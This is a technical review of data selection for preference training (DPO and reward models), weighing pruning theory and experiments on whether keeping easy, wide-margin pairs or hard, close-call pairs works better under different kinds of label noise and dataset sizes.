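$$q(t)=\begin{cases}\mathbf{1}\big[|t|\le c\big]\ \text{(keep hard)} & \text{if } \rho\to 1 \text{ and } \rho_*\to 1,\\[2pt] \mathbf{1}\big[|t|\ge c\big]\ \text{(keep easy)} & \text{if } \rho<1 \text{ and } \rho_*\to 1.\end{cases}$$

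If the labeller and pruner are both accurate, it is best to keep the hard examples. If the labeller is poor but the pruner is accurate, it is best to keep the easy ones, even with unlimited data.

The theorem's result for accurate labellers is weaker than it looks, because it compares errors that both go to zero with unlimited data when all three directions coincide. With a good labeller, the practical advantage of hard examples comes from finite pools, which the perceptron theory already covered. The result for poor labellers is new, and it involves large differences in error.

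### Why easy examples can win for good

When the pruner is perfect and the labeller is tilted, they disagree only on inputs in the wedge between their boundaries. Most of that wedge lies close to the pruner's boundary, so hard examples show the student exactly where the labeller's incorrect boundary lies. Far from the pruner's boundary, the labeller is nearly always right, so easy examples give the student little information about the tilt.

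The formulas make this precise. Let $z$ be an input's coordinate along the pruner's direction, let $\tau$ be the cotangent of the angle between pruner and labeller, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. In the data-rich limit, the angle $\psi$ between the student and the pruner satisfies

$$\tan\psi=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[2\varphi(\tau z)]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|z|\,(2\Phi(\tau|z|)-1)\big]},$$

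where every average runs over the kept examples. If pruning leaves only examples with very large $|z|$, then $\varphi(\tau z)$ is almost zero and so is $\psi$, and the student copies the pruner. If it leaves only examples with $z$ near zero, $\psi$ approaches the full angle between pruner and labeller, and the student copies the labeller.

The table applies this formula to a pruner and a labeller 36 degrees apart. It shows the student's test error with unlimited data, first assuming the pruner is right and then assuming the labeller is right.

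| Examples kept | Pruner perfect, labeller wrong on 20% | Labeller perfect, pruner wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Easiest half | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| All | 20.0% | 0% |
| Hardest half | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Hardest fifth | 19.9% | 0.1% |

In each row, both columns use the same training sets. Only the location of the truth differs, and this reverses the advice on whether to keep easy or hard examples. Keeping easy examples means trusting the scorer over the labeller, which helps only if that trust is justified.

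A developer can measure how often the scorer and labeller disagree, but cannot tell from the same data which of them is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues found that their reward model contradicted 20 to 30% of the labels in four public datasets. If all these disagreements were systematic, the angle between scorer and labeller would be 36 to 54 degrees, at least as large as in the table. To choose between the table's columns, the developer needs an outside check, such as a few hundred pairs carefully labelled by experts.

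If the same reward model both labels the pairs and scores them, a student trained on unlimited data still ends up with the reward model's errors under either rule. Pruning can still speed up learning from a finite pool, but it can't correct those errors.

The result also depends on mistakes being rare far from the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a regression version in which the label is a number, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_g$ plus noise, so the labeller's error is as visible far from the boundary as near it. With no noise, unlimited data and a fixed keep fraction, the student in this version learns all of the labeller's error, whichever examples it keeps. Something similar could happen with preference pairs if a judge's bias toward long answers were strong enough to override large differences in quality, because the wide-gap pairs would then carry the bias too.

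### Discarding the labels that the pruner disputes

A pruner that can rank examples can also check their labels. Dohmatob and colleagues call a rule label-aware if it keeps an example only when

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_o)\quad\text{and}\quad q(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_o)=1.$$

The example must pass the difficulty test, and its label must be the one the pruner would have given.

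We can check a preference pair's label by the sign of its explicit margin, which is positive when the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Keeping the pairs with the largest positive margins is therefore already label-aware. The keep-hard rule ignores the sign, because it keeps the pairs with margins closest to zero, whether positive or negative. A label-aware version would keep the pairs with the smallest positive margins.

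The check matters most for hard examples. With the perfect pruner (the table's middle column), 43% of the labels in the hardest fifth are wrong. Removing those examples lowers the student's error from 19.9% to below 4%, about as low as with the unfiltered easiest fifth. The disadvantage of hard examples in Theorem 2 therefore comes largely from their wrong labels.

An experiment by Dohmatob and colleagues fits this. Over several rounds, they trained an image classifier on labels that an earlier version of it had produced. Accuracy fell from round to round when they used all the examples, but held steady when they used only hard examples that passed the label check.

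Like the keep-easy rule, the check removes labels that the pruner disagrees with, whether or not they are wrong. A pruner identical to the labeller therefore removes nothing, and a pruner worse than the labeller mostly removes correct labels.

### The evidence so far

Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four regimes, pairing a perfect or a flawed labeller with a pool of 100 or 5,000 examples. In each, they compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random set of the same size. With the flawed labeller, pruning did not help at either pool size. With the perfect labeller, it helped only in the pool of 5,000, where a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error.

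This agrees with the view that hard examples need both plentiful data and good labels. But the simulation had no keep-easy arm, so it can't show a crossover from easy to hard. The reported settings for the perfect labeller are also inconsistent. Both labeller and pruner are aligned exactly with the truth ($\rho=\rho_*=1$), so the cosine between them would have to be 1, but it is given as 0.5.

Dohmatob and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet. A vision transformer both labelled the images and scored their difficulty, and its quality depended on how many images it had trained on. Keeping easy images gave the lower error when that number was 160,000, and keeping hard images did when it was 1.2 million. In the second case, the result came close to that of a model trained on the true labels. They held the number of training steps constant, so longer training does not explain the larger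 dataset's advantage.

Data size and labeller quality rose together in this experiment, so either could explain a switch from easy to hard. The noiseless theory predicts the switch because there were more images, and Theorem 2 predicts it because the labels were better. The experiment also doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, which require an accurate pruner alongside the poor labeller, because the same model served as both. Separating the two explanations would require growing the pool with a fixed labeller, or varying labeller quality with a fixed pool.

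Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models that learn mathematics from worked solutions. Two projects, LIMO and s1, had reported that training on about a thousand well-chosen hard problems could give better results than training on far larger sets. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, the Qwen2.5 32B model scored 16.5% before this training, 53.3% after training on the 59,000 examples in the s1 pool, and 56.7% after training on 1,000 examples selected from that pool. A model trained on a separate set of 114,000 examples scored 50.2%. But on the hardest AIME questions, more data generally helped. The score was 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million, though one set of 114,000 gave only 47.9%.

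They interpret the results to mean that the base model is a strong labeller for most problems, so a few hard examples are enough, but a weak labeller for the hardest problems, so it needs many examples. They proposed this interpretation after seeing the results and did not measure $\rho$ for either group of questions, so the figures are compatible with the theory but do not test it. Treating the base model as the labeller is also odd because, as they say elsewhere, a larger model such as DeepSeek's R1 writes the solutions in these projects. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the advantage of the selected 1,000 examples over the full s1 pool amounts to one question.

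### When the errors are random

Theorem 2 concerns a labeller who makes systematic errors, giving the same wrong answer every time the same kind of input comes up. Much of the noise in human preference labels is instead random and most common when the two responses are almost equally good.

Suppose that the difference in true reward between two responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the hardest fifth of pairs, the true rewards differ by less than 0.51, and about 44% of the labels are wrong. In the easiest fifth, they differ by more than 2.56, and about 4% of the labels are wrong. Across all pairs, 22% of the labels are wrong. Two independent labellers would agree on about 70% of all pairs, close to the 72.6% reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, so the assumed standard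 deviation seems plausible.

The tilted labeller in the table has nearly the same error profile as Bradley-Terry noise. It is wrong on 20% of all inputs, 43% of the hardest fifth and a little over 1% of the easiest fifth. But the two kinds of noise have very different effects. The tilted labeller's mistakes are all biased in the same direction, so more hard examples only reinforce the wrong boundary. Bradley-Terry noise has no such bias, and the better response wins more than half the time however small the true margin, so with enough hard pairs the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

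This distinction explains why two theoretical papers on noise that varies from example to example reach seemingly contradictory conclusions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which a method that finds the best classifier on noisy data also finds the best one on clean data. Bradley-Terry noise is benign in this sense because no pair is mislabeled more than half the time. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without clean examples or strong assumptions, the worst-case error can't fall below a constant proportional to the average noise rate. Their worst case includes systematic noise, which more data do not remove.

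*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) gives the closest theory of data selection for Bradley-Terry noise. In its setup, a developer has a pool of unlabelled examples and a surrogate model that can predict their labels better than chance. The developer selects a subset, collects labels for it and trains on those labelled examples. The labels are random, with a probability that depends on the input. In the logistic version, this probability has the Bradley-Terry form when the input is the difference between two responses' features.

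Suppose first that labels are plentiful relative to the number of parameters. If $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability of a positive label, Kolossov and colleagues show that the best selection without reweighting takes the examples with the highest values of

$$Z(\mathbf{x})=p(\mathbf{x})\,\big(1-p(\mathbf{x})\big)\;\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{x}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ summarizes the information in the examples already selected, and $\mathbf{Q}$ specifies which errors matter. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 at a true margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so it favours hard examples despite their noise. The label of an easy pair is so predictable that collecting it adds little information. The remaining factor favours inputs unlike those already selected, so the best set doesn't consist only of ties, and its composition changes with the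 keep fraction.

The average of $p(1-p)$ measures how informative a binary label is about which response is better. With the normally distributed margins above, it is 0.245 in the hardest fifth, 0.151 in the whole pool and 0.035 in the easiest fifth. A label from the hardest fifth is therefore about as informative as 1.6 random labels or 7 labels from the easiest fifth. This assumes a perfect scorer and a logistic model trained until its loss stops falling.

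Random noise limits the advantage of hard pairs when data are plentiful but does not remove it. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25, no selection of hard pairs from this pool can make a label worth more than about 1.7 random ones. In the noiseless perceptron, the advantage over random selection had no such limit and kept growing as the target error fell. With Bradley-Terry noise, the angle between student and truth shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels under any fixed selection rule, so choosing hard pairs reduces the constant factor but does not change the exponent.

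Label noise increases the advantage of easy pairs when data are scarce. A student with few examples mostly averages them, and without noise the easiest fifth of pairs moves that average towards the truth about 14 times as strongly as the hardest fifth. With the Bradley-Terry noise above, the ratio rises to nearly 80, because wrong labels cancel most of what the hard pairs would have contributed. Noise also reduces the advantage of hard pairs when data are plentiful, which suggests that the crossover comes at a larger amount of data than in the noiseless theory.

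The better choice also depends on how long the model trains. The first step of DPO weights every pair equally, so a model stopped after one small step has in effect only averaged its pairs. With so little training, easy pairs work better than hard ones at every dataset size, provided the scorer is accurate. Hard pairs work better only if training runs long enough for the model to learn the easy pairs and for DPO to give them little weight.

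In agreement with Sorscher and colleagues, Kolossov and colleagues find that when a model has many parameters relative to the number of labels, the selection must sometimes favour easy examples over hard ones. They also find cases where favouring hard examples helps but taking only the very hardest fails badly. Their selection rule keeps each example with probability proportional to $[p(1-p)]^a$, where $a$ sets the direction and strength of the preference. A positive $a$ favours hard examples, a negative one favours easy examples, and values near zero select almost at random.

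If the logistic model is correct and labels are plentiful, training on a selected subset can't beat training on everything, because even a noisy label adds some information. But Kolossov and colleagues construct examples in which the model is wrong and discarding data provably lowers the error. On a real image-classification task with 34,345 examples and 2,048 features, some selected subsets also gave a lower test error than the full set. So if pruning a preference dataset improves the results, probably either its labels contain systematic errors beyond random Bradley-Terry noise, or the model that learns from them doesn't fit how people choose.

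The scorer in the image experiment did not need to be very good, since a surrogate trained on 1,472 images selected about as well as one trained on 14,720. This is more encouraging than the noiseless theory, in which strict pruning needs a very accurate score. However, the comparison covers a single task, and a rule that is merely weighted towards hard examples can work with less accurate scores than one that keeps only the top of the ranking.

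Real preference datasets contain both random and systematic errors. A reward model's errors are all systematic, so Theorem 2 describes its labels better. The errors in GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores are also closer to systematic than to random. Human labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, but labellers may also share biases that won't average out however many labels are collected.

### Telling hard pairs from mislabelled ones

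If hard examples are valuable once their labels are right, a developer would want to keep them and discard only the mislabelled ones, but common difficulty scores separate the two poorly. *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (2023) points out that models are also uncertain about mislabelled examples, so methods that favour uncertain examples can select them as if they were informative. Scores that use the label are especially prone to this problem. An easily recognised image with the wrong label has a high loss and a high EL2N score (the measure Sorscher and colleagues used on CIFAR-10), so it counts as very hard.

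The type of score used to select preference pairs determines which wrong labels enter the training set. A wrong label on a wide-gap pair gives a strongly negative explicit margin, so a rule that keeps margins near zero excludes it. A rule that keeps the pairs with the highest loss selects it first. Both rules could be described as selecting hard pairs, but the first fills the training set with close calls and the second fills it with wrongly labeled pairs.

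*Beyond Loss Values* (2026) separates hard but correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones by tracking how their losses change over time. In its experiments, both groups began with high losses that overlapped almost completely. The losses of the correctly labelled examples then fell steadily, in step with a reference trend, while those of the mislabelled examples moved erratically. A score based on how closely each example's loss followed the trend could therefore distinguish the groups even though the size of the loss could not.

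An older approach, *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), drops the hard examples. It estimates how often each class is mislabelled and trains only on examples whose labels a first classifier rates as credible. It argues that when mislabelling is heavy, these confident examples are informative even though many lie far from the boundary. This matches Theorem 2's advice to keep easy examples, but it comes from a different noise model, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the class rather than the margin.

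Methods for finding mislabelled examples assume that each example has one right label. That assumption holds for a wide-gap preference pair with a reversed label, but it may not hold for a near tie. If 55% of people prefer one response and 45% prefer the other, a label favouring the second reflects a minority opinion, not an error, and its loss curve may look the same as that of a label favouring the first. Detecting the split would require several labels for the same pair.

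## The case for keeping easy pairs

Keeping only pairs with large positive margins discards both close calls and wrong labels, so a developer doesn't need to tell them apart. Several research groups recommend this rule for any amount of data, which would mean that hard pairs never become the better choice. They usually argue that hard pairs contain too much noise. But some of the evidence comes from experiments designed to exclude noise, where the advantage of easy pairs needs a different explanation.

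### How noise shrinks what a model learns

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of the argument from noise. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega^*$, so a pair's true margin is $d=\langle\Delta\phi,\omega^*\rangle$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The labeller responds to $d+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is an error from outside this linear model, such as a lapse of attention or a flaw in the reward model that assigns the labels. The chance of a correct label is therefore $\sigma(d+\zeta)$.

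Errors in the perceived margin make labels less accurate on average, even when they are equally likely in both directions. The logistic curve flattens as the margin grows, so an error that narrows the margin lowers accuracy more than an equal error the other way raises it. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error $\zeta$ is +1.5 half the time and −1.5 the other half. The label is correct with probability 0.97 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, or 0.80 on average, compared with 0.88 without errors. A model trained on many such labels learns a margin of about 1.4, which corresponds to 0.80. Its weights are therefore closer to zero, an effect Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. When the errors are so large that either label is equally likely, the best-fitting weights are zero.

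Selecting pairs with large noisy margins has the opposite effect and makes the weights larger. Errors seldom reverse a wide gap, so fewer labels are wrong. The selection also favours pairs whose errors point towards the label. In the example, keeping only pairs with $d+\zeta$ above 3 leaves just the cases where $\zeta$ is +1.5, and the model learns a margin of 3.5, well above the true margin of 2. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and argue that it can offset the shrinkage. They add that if the chosen response scores higher in every kept pair, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

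Shrinkage by itself may do little harm. If it multiplies every weight by the same factor, the model ranks every pair as before. DPO's formula for the best policy divides the reward by $\beta$, so shrinking all rewards by a third has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half. A developer could reverse that by lowering $\beta$, without discarding any pairs. Inflation can also do harm. When Deng and colleagues trained two models on 6,000 high-margin pairs and lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than ten percentage points.

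The argument also ignores dataset size. Its loss is an average over all possible pairs, as if the supply were unlimited, so it cannot show that easy pairs are better at every dataset size. Kolossov and colleagues did account for the number of labels, and in their theory Bradley-Terry noise limits the advantage of hard examples when labels are plentiful but doesn't remove it. The stronger part of the argument is the observation that wide-gap pairs have fewer wrong labels.

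### Combining two margins

A developer who selects pairs by margin must first estimate the margin, and different scorers can give very different estimates. Deng and colleagues found that explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones. But implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can score pairs for a larger one.

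Their selection method, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), uses both kinds of margin:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the pool. Deng and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, and 2,000 pairs.
2. Score every pair in the pool twice. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward, provides the explicit margin. The small model, compared with its own state before DPO, provides the implicit one.
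3. Convert each margin into an estimated probability that the label is correct. A margin of −2 or less becomes 0, a margin at or above an upper limit becomes 1, and values in between fall on a straight line.
4. Combine the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest results.

The formula for the last step is

$$p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Two scores of 0.7 combine to 0.84, while scores of 0.95 and 0.1 combine to 0.68. A pair with two fairly high scores therefore ranks above a pair with one very high score and one low score. The conversion also gives close calls too low a probability. If the upper limit is 10, a margin of zero becomes a probability of 0.17, although a tie should give 0.5.

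The formula assumes that the two scorers make independent errors. If both overrate long answers, a long but mediocre response gets credit for its length twice. The weak correlation between the two margins suggests that shared errors are not dominant, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Two thousand pairs

Deng and colleagues compared easy, hard and reversed pairs directly by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The pools contained 92,858 pairs for TL;DR, 86,372 for HH and 61,135 for UltraFeedback, so they kept between 2% and 3.5% of each. After removing extreme outliers, they took the pairs with the largest margins (easy), a random sample of those with margins between −1 and 1 (hard), or the pairs with the most negative margins (reversed). GPT-4 judged the results, using the prompts of the first AlpacaEval for UltraFeedback. The win rates there are so high because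 the baseline is an older and weaker model than the one in AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
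| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The results for explicit margins support keeping easy pairs. On all three datasets, pairs with explicit margins near zero did worse than both random pairs and pairs with the largest margins. On UltraFeedback, the differences are far larger than chance would produce with 805 prompts.

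On HH, the pairs with the largest explicit margins scored two points below random pairs, though with 400 test prompts a difference that small could be chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reward model was scoring unfamiliar kinds of preferences. The result for implicit margins fits this explanation, since they came from a model trained on HH itself, and choosing pairs by them worked much better there. But the same procedure failed badly on TL;DR, where the pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than both random pairs and pairs with implicit margins near zero, even though the scoring model had trained on TL;DR. Neither kind of margin is reliable on its own, so a developer who wants to keep the easy pairs also needs to know which scorer to trust on that dataset. BeeS, which combines the two kinds of margin, did well on all three datasets and far outperformed either one alone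 on TL;DR.

Training loss fell about as fast on the most negative pairs, whose labels are reversed, as on the most positive ones, but it levelled off at a higher value on pairs near zero. A model learns a consistently wrong preference as readily as a consistently right one, so a fast-falling loss is no evidence that the pairs are good.

On TL;DR, some of a small selected set's advantage over the full dataset comes from training less, whichever pairs the set contains. Training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on all 92,858 by almost ten points. Every run made two passes over its data, so the full set involved 46 times as much training.

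The pruning theory predicts much the same pattern. In the perceptron model, the point at which hard examples become better than easy ones depends mainly on the number of examples kept, and 2,000 pairs seen twice may well be too few for hard pairs to be better. An experiment at this one size cannot show whether easy pairs are always better or only better when data are scarce.

### Six thousand pairs

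A second experiment used 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models and 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each of two pools. The "Base" version had only general supervised fine-tuning, while the "Instruct" version had already been through Meta's post-training. One pool was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, has the same kinds of prompts, but its responses come from Llama-3-Instruct. A small reward model scored five sampled responses for each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

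| Pairs used for training | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| "Low-gap" | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
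| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Whole dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

Selecting pairs by either kind of large margin beat random selection in every column, but did worse than using the whole dataset in three of eight comparisons. BeeS came first in all four columns, although its lead over selecting the largest implicit margins on UltraFeedback is far too small to be meaningful.

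Deng and colleagues selected the "low-gap" pairs by instruction-following difficulty, a score based on how much the prompt helps a model predict the response, rather than by explicit margin. A pair is low-gap when both responses have nearly the same score. One response can still be much better than the other, so the low-gap set may contain many easy pairs. Low-gap pairs beat random pairs in three of the four columns and the largest explicit margins in one, but these results don't necessarily count against keeping easy pairs. The 6,000-pair experiment has no set with explicit or implicit margins near zero, so it shows that easy pairs beat random ones at this size but doesn't compare them with hard ones.

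The low-gap pairs helped the Instruct models much more than the Base models. On UltraFeedback, they beat random pairs by 5.5 points for Instruct and 1.6 for Base. If similar responses do make a pair harder in some respect, this result would fit the idea that a more capable model gains more from difficult comparisons.

Tests on other models provide weak further evidence for this. Training on 6,000 pairs selected by BeeS instead of the full set raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the gain was only 0.2 points, although the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. The larger model was also stronger before training, so either its size or its prior ability could explain the smaller gain.

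The advantage also held for data that the model generated during training. In each of three rounds, Deng and colleagues sampled new responses to 20,000 prompts, paired the best with the worst, and trained either on all the pairs or on 5,000 selected by BeeS. After the third round, the selected pairs gave the Instruct model a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% for all the pairs, and gave the Base model 32.3%, compared with 29.0%. Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest gap available in one reward model's scores, but many of these pairs were ambiguous by the scores of a second, similarly rated reward model, and BeeS removed them.

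### Noisy labels and informative ones

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach a similar recommendation with a different argument. Most datasets contain one label per pair. If the better response wins with probability $p$, an ideal loss would give weight $p$ to the label that favors it and $1-p$ to the opposite label, while the usual loss gives the single recorded label a weight of 1. Buying enough labels to estimate $p$ directly would be very expensive. They calculate that a pair with $p=0.7$ needs 81 labels to estimate $p$ to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

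They therefore look for pairs on which the usual loss is already close to the ideal one. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's margin for the better response, and suppose that this response is also the one that the label names. The squared difference between the two losses is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$ for each pair, and Lin and colleagues write its average as

$$\text{MSE}=\Big[\operatorname{Var}(p)+\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\times\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big].$$

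The first factor is small when preferences are strong and similar across pairs, so they advise keeping pairs whose margins are large and consistent.

The second factor weakens this argument, because keeping pairs with larger margins raises the average squared margin. The product form also requires the two factors to be independent, but $p$ depends on the margin. For a well-fitted model, the error per pair is 0.008 at a margin of 0.2, 0.072 at a margin of 1 and 0.020 at a margin of 3. By this measure the easy pair is better than the intermediate one, but the hardest pair is best, because at a tie the loss is the same whichever response the label names.

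A better argument for keeping easy pairs is that they give steadier gradient updates. Counting both right and wrong labels, the randomness of a label adds noise to the gradient with variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest for a tie and shrinks as the margin grows. But Kolossov and colleagues use the same quantity to measure how informative a label is, and by that measure hard pairs are better.

Near a tie, the label is most random, but the loss also responds most strongly to a change in the estimated margin. In a logistic model with many labels, the variance of the final estimate is proportional to the noise divided by the square of that sensitivity. Since both equal $p(1-p)$, the result is $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is smallest near a tie, so hard pairs give the more precise estimate. With few labels, or training that stops early, the model doesn't get far enough to benefit from the extra sensitivity,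 and the steadier updates from easy pairs help more. Lin and colleagues' concern with noise therefore supports easy pairs for small datasets and short training, but not for every amount of data and training.

They set aside 40,000 of the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH for reinforcement learning and trained an initial reward model on the rest. They then scored those training pairs with the model and kept the ones with the largest absolute margins. Selecting by absolute margin can let in reversed pairs, which did great damage in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The risk is smaller here because the reward model was trained to fit the labels on these same pairs.

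To check whether the reward model's margins reflected real clarity, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs and agreed with the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest margins, it gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40%. Pairs with larger margins therefore tended to get more consistent verdicts from GPT-4, though the two measures were far from perfectly matched.

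Lin and colleagues report that reward models trained on the filtered pairs had higher "calibrated accuracy" and produced better language models, and that filtering also helped DPO. Calibrated accuracy is the accuracy implied by the reward model's own margins under Bradley-Terry, so it rises whenever the margins widen, even if the model ranks no additional pair correctly. Training on large margins is likely to widen them. The better language models are more relevant evidence, although GPT-4 judged those too.

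Lin and colleagues' success on HH seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who found no benefit from large explicit margins on the same dataset. The difference probably comes from the reward models. Lin and colleagues used one trained on HH, while Deng and colleagues used a general-purpose one. Deng and colleagues' implicit margins, which also came from a model trained on HH, worked well.

### How wide the gap should be

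If a wide gap is good, the widest gap might be best. Developers who sample responses from their own model can test this, because they can choose which responses to pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled many responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then compared the 21 possible pairings of seven positions in the score distribution: the best, the worst, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

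Pairs with small margins did badly, which is consistent with the case for easy pairs. But pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it worked better than pairing the best response with the worst, which gives the widest margin.

The difference between these rules depends on how many responses a developer samples. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of 5 responses are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart. With 100 responses the gap grows to 5.0, because both extremes move further from the mean. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples but rejecting the worst of only 5, however many are sampled. With 100 samples, the average gap is then about 3.7 standard deviations, close to the gap of 4 in the successful pairing, and the chosen response still improves as the developer samples more.

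Margins can therefore be too large as well as too small. This may be because the worst of a hundred responses is often broken in some obvious way, and a model that already avoids such failures learns little from another example. Deng and colleagues may have avoided some of this problem in their 2,000-pair test by removing extreme outliers before selection. Neither finding favours hard pairs, since a gap of four standard deviations is still wide.

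Some developers of open models also widen the gap on purpose. According to slides from the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models from human feedback, the developers of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, included weak models among those that generated responses and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also used pairs from a simpler recipe, in which a small model writes the chosen response and an even smaller one writes the rejected response. Model size determines which response is labeled as chosen, so nobody has to judge the pair.

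### Easy pairs without noise

All these experiments mix difficulty with noise. When hard pairs do badly on UltraFeedback or HH, the reason could be that close comparisons teach less, or that more of them have wrong labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao et al., 2025) found that dropping difficult examples helped more on a dataset with known labelling errors than on a cleaner one, which suggests that noise accounts for part of the effect.

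Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, designed their study to separate a pair's difficulty from doubt about its label. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the true rewards. The gap between two responses' scores then measures difficulty exactly, and a pair can be hard without its label being doubtful. They compared easy and hard pairs in reward modelling, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

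Easy pairs consistently gave better results than hard ones in all three cases. The advantage was greatest for smaller base models, and it persisted when Wibisono and colleagues added noise to the reward estimates. Training on only the easiest 20% of the data often matched or exceeded training on all of it.

This result is the most important evidence for keeping easy pairs. If easy pairs keep their advantage when there is no noise, noise can't be the whole explanation, and cleaning the labels would not be enough to make hard pairs the better choice. The result also counts against the idea that easy pairs only looked better because a poor scorer had introduced many errors into the hard set. It held across three training methods, so it is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the DPO loss.

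One possible explanation is that easy pairs have better chosen responses. If two responses' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, each additional point of margin raises the expected score of the chosen response by half a point. DPO on easy pairs would therefore steer the model towards better answers as well as giving it clearer contrasts. But this cannot explain the result for reward models, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising both equally would leave the loss unchanged.

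The pruning theory offers an explanation that also applies to reward models. Even without noise, it predicts that easy examples work better when data are scarce, because they point more directly towards the teacher. It also predicts that the easiest fifth should nearly match the full set when the student does little more than average its examples, as a perceptron with very little data does. Each example in the easiest fifth has an average component of 1.75 along the teacher's direction, compared with 0.80 in the whole pool. But the whole pool is five times as large, so averaging over it reduces noise by a further factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24. The two effects almost cancel, giving the easiest fifth a signal-to-noise ratio 98% as high as the full set's.

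With more data, this near-equality disappears. In the perceptron model, a student trained on the easiest fifth needs a pool about twice as large to reach 5% error as a student trained on everything does. So under the pruning theory, when the easiest 20% match the full dataset, as Wibisono and colleagues often found, this suggests that the data were scarce or the training short. On that reading, their result confirms the theory's prediction for scarce data but doesn't test its prediction for abundant data. The stronger claim, that easy pairs are better for any amount of data, would require their advantage to persist as the pool and the kept set both grow large.

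The effect of model size fits this reading if the need for easy pairs depends on how much the model already knows, rather than on the ratio of examples to parameters. Wibisono and colleagues found that larger models benefit from hard pairs before smaller ones do, even though smaller models have more data relative to their size. A weaker base model still lacks the coarse information that easy pairs provide, while a stronger one has acquired much of it in pretraining and needs fewer easy pairs. Deng and colleagues' small gain with Qwen-2.5-14B would fit the same pattern.

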